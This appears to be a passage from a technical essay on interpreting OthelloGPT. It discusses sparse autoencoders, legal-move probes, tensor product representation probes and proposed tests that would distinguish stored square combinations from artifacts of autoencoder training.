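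Most of the Othello autoencoders are trained on activations from the end of the sixth layer. At that point, the residual stream contains information about individual squares as well as the output of the pattern neurons in the fifth and sixth layers. A faithful dictionary for that layer could therefore include features for single squares, patterns and legal moves.

Combinations can also arise before the model has finished computing the board. One neuron in the second layer fires when the latest move is on a4 and the next two squares in line, b4 and c4, are occupied, and it pushes b4, c4 and d4 towards "theirs" together. The rule doesn't take account of the colours of b4 and c4, so the neuron sometimes fires by mistake and later layers have to correct the result. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggested a reason for such rough rules. Which discs flip now depends on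 which discs flipped earlier, but a transformer cannot feed its finished board for one move back into the early layers for the next, so those layers have to start from partial information. An autoencoder trained on them might reasonably return a feature for b4, c4 and d4 together.

### Legal moves

The model scores each move with a weighted sum of its final-layer activations, and these scores separate legal from illegal moves almost perfectly. Legal moves must therefore have their own directions in that layer. If a successful probe were enough to establish something as a unit of the model, legal moves would count as units just as squares would.

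Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the model's top moves were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the first at which probes read all 64 squares correctly. This became more common as the board filled. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. The test for the board is strict, since one wrong square counts as a failure, but looser versions gave similar results. Edits to single squares still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model still uses the board there.

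Cao and colleagues tested a different kind of legality by training a linear probe to detect whether the move just played was illegal. They took real games and replaced one move with an illegal one, then applied the probe to the activations after that move. After the sixth layer, the probe was right 89.0% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.94. A second probe classified moves as legal, onto a filled square, flanking nothing, or possible only for the other player. It was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

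This probe reads one property of the latest move, whichever square it was on, so it doesn't show that the model has a separate direction for "e6 is legal". The model's training games contained no illegal moves, so the probe may partly detect that the input is unusual. Cao and colleagues did not test whether changing the probe's direction changes the model's predictions. The result shows that a property that depends on several squares can be read linearly at the same layer where autoencoders fail to recover most squares. But the evidence that the model uses this property is weaker than the evidence that it uses single squares.

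### Tensor product probes

The usual linear probe learns 192 separate directions, one for each state of each square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions are built from a smaller set of shared parts. Their probe learns a vector $r_s$ for each square and a vector $f_c$ for each of the states mine, theirs and empty. It also learns a linear map $M$ that turns the activations $h$ into a small matrix. The score for square $s$ being in state $c$ is

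$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top\, M(h)\, f_c.$$

To read the state of e5, the probe combines the vector for e5 with the vector for each of the three states and picks the highest score. It uses the same state vectors for every square. With 52 numbers per square and two per state, the probe has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe's separate directions. When Cao and colleagues trained both kinds under the same conditions, the tensor product probe was 99.20% accurate and the linear probe 99.37%.

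Edits made with the tensor product probe, including edits to several squares at once, changed the predicted moves as intended with almost no errors. The success of the multi-square edits suggests that squares can be changed fairly independently. However, Lee and colleagues tried every combination of ten strengths for each edit in each position, so the results show how well the edits can work with the best strengths for that position.

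The probe is too small to read every square independently. Each of the 60 playable squares needs two numbers to distinguish three states, and each of the four central squares needs only one because it is never empty. Independent readings of the whole board therefore need $60 \times 2 + 4 = 124$ numbers, but the matrix $M(h)$ has only $52 \times 2 = 104$. Some readings must overlap, so changing one changes others a little. The linear probe has no such limit and makes about a fifth fewer errors, so the model seems to keep some information that the shared code loses.

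Lee and colleagues tested whether any compression method would do as well by using truncated singular value decomposition, a standard method, to reduce the linear probe to its most important directions. With the same number of parameters as the tensor product probe, the reduced probe was only 85% accurate, and it needed about 50% more parameters to reach 99%. They conclude that the shared structure is more than a low number of dimensions. A fairer comparison would retrain the reduced probe, since the tensor product probe was trained within its limits and the reduced one was not.

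The vectors for the squares also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belong to its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explains 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are. To see how much of this comes from the method, Lee and colleagues replaced the model's activations with artificial ones, in which each state of each square had a random vector. Distance then explained 24% of the variation. Much of the layout therefore comes from the model's activations, though some comes from how discs occur together in real games.

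Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model stores the board in this form. Their probe, when multiplied out, is still a linear probe with one direction for every square and state. With 64 numbers per square instead of 52, it reproduces the ordinary linear probe. Different sets of square and state vectors can also give identical scores.

### What a shared code would mean for an autoencoder

An autoencoder adds up separate features, so it can't express that "e5 is theirs" and "d5 is theirs" use the same vector for "theirs". It could still learn a feature for each statement, because each square state would add a fixed vector to the activations even under a tensor product code. Such a code therefore doesn't explain the missing squares by itself.

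If neighbouring squares have similar vectors, they would be harder to separate, because a feature that points along the part the vectors share will respond to several squares. This could explain why Huben's feature for f2 to f6 also responded weakly to the neighbouring line. Lee and colleagues raise the possibility that some autoencoder features correspond to such interactions between parts, but they did not train any autoencoders.

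Overlap also complicates the edits, because adding the probe direction for e5 shifts the reading of any square whose direction is not at right angles to it. One of the methods in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* avoids this by calculating the smallest change to the activations that produces the desired linear probe reading for every square.

A chess model may represent a piece's type and colour separately. Davis and colleagues found that the probe direction for a piece of a given type and colour is approximately the sum of a direction for the type and a direction for the colour. If the model stores pieces that way, a dictionary could describe a square with six features for type and two for colour instead of 12 for the combinations. Such a dictionary would score low on coverage, because a feature for "a knight of either colour on f3" does not precisely detect a white knight there.

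### The dispute over ontology

Bloom objected to Huben that experimenters don't get to choose which concepts the model uses. Later evidence gives several reasons to doubt that squares are the only units it uses. The model responds to edits of flips as well as squares, and many neurons detect patterns of several discs. Legal moves have separate directions by the last layer, and the representations of squares may themselves consist of shared parts. The 192 square states are then one of several descriptions of the activations, and researchers chose it because people see the board that way. A dictionary of patterns and legal moves may be a better guide to what the later layers do.

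Huben replied that a method can find many interpretable features and still miss a description that people could easily use. He was relying on probes that could read the squares. The edits strengthen his case, because someone who knows the direction for e5 can change the model's predicted moves and say in advance what the new ones will be. An autoencoder that finds no feature for e5 therefore misses a means of control as well as a description.

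Linear probes on the Othello model worked only after researchers labeled discs as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. Researchers therefore did not simply impose squares on the model, because they had to find labels that worked, and those labels still described single squares.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different uses of a dictionary. Features for lines give little help in finding out what the model represents about e5, even if the model uses all of them. But a list of squares can't fully explain how the model finds legal moves, because it leaves out the neurons that do much of that computation.

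### Where the two explanations make different predictions

An autoencoder might return a combination of squares because the model stores only single squares and the autoencoder's training merged them, or because the model stores the combination itself. The table lists four tests that could distinguish these explanations. None appears to have a published result for an Othello autoencoder.

| Test | If training merges squares | If the model stores the combination |
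|---|---|---|
| Train an autoencoder on artificial activations that contain only single squares | Features for combinations still appear | Most features match single squares |
| Switch off the pattern neurons before collecting the activations for training | Features for combinations remain | Many of them disappear |
| Remove every square direction, then train a linear probe for a line such as f2 to f6 | The probe fails | The probe can still read the line |
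| Add a line feature's direction, and compare this with editing the same squares one by one | The predicted moves change in the same way | The line feature has an additional effect |

Lee and colleagues have already made the artificial activations for the first test. They gave each square state a random vector and added up the 64 vectors for each real board. The sums keep the patterns that occur in the games, but no neurons were involved that could have computed a combination. If an autoencoder trained on these sums had coverage as low as one trained on the real model's activations, the low coverage could not be evidence that the model stores combinations.

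A probe might predict the line even after all the square directions have been removed, because the activations may still contain related information, such as which moves are legal or which discs have just flipped. The probe's success would be evidence that the model stores the line itself only if the probe predicted the line better than those other properties do. Results may also differ between features, since the model could store some combinations of squares while the autoencoder's training creates others.
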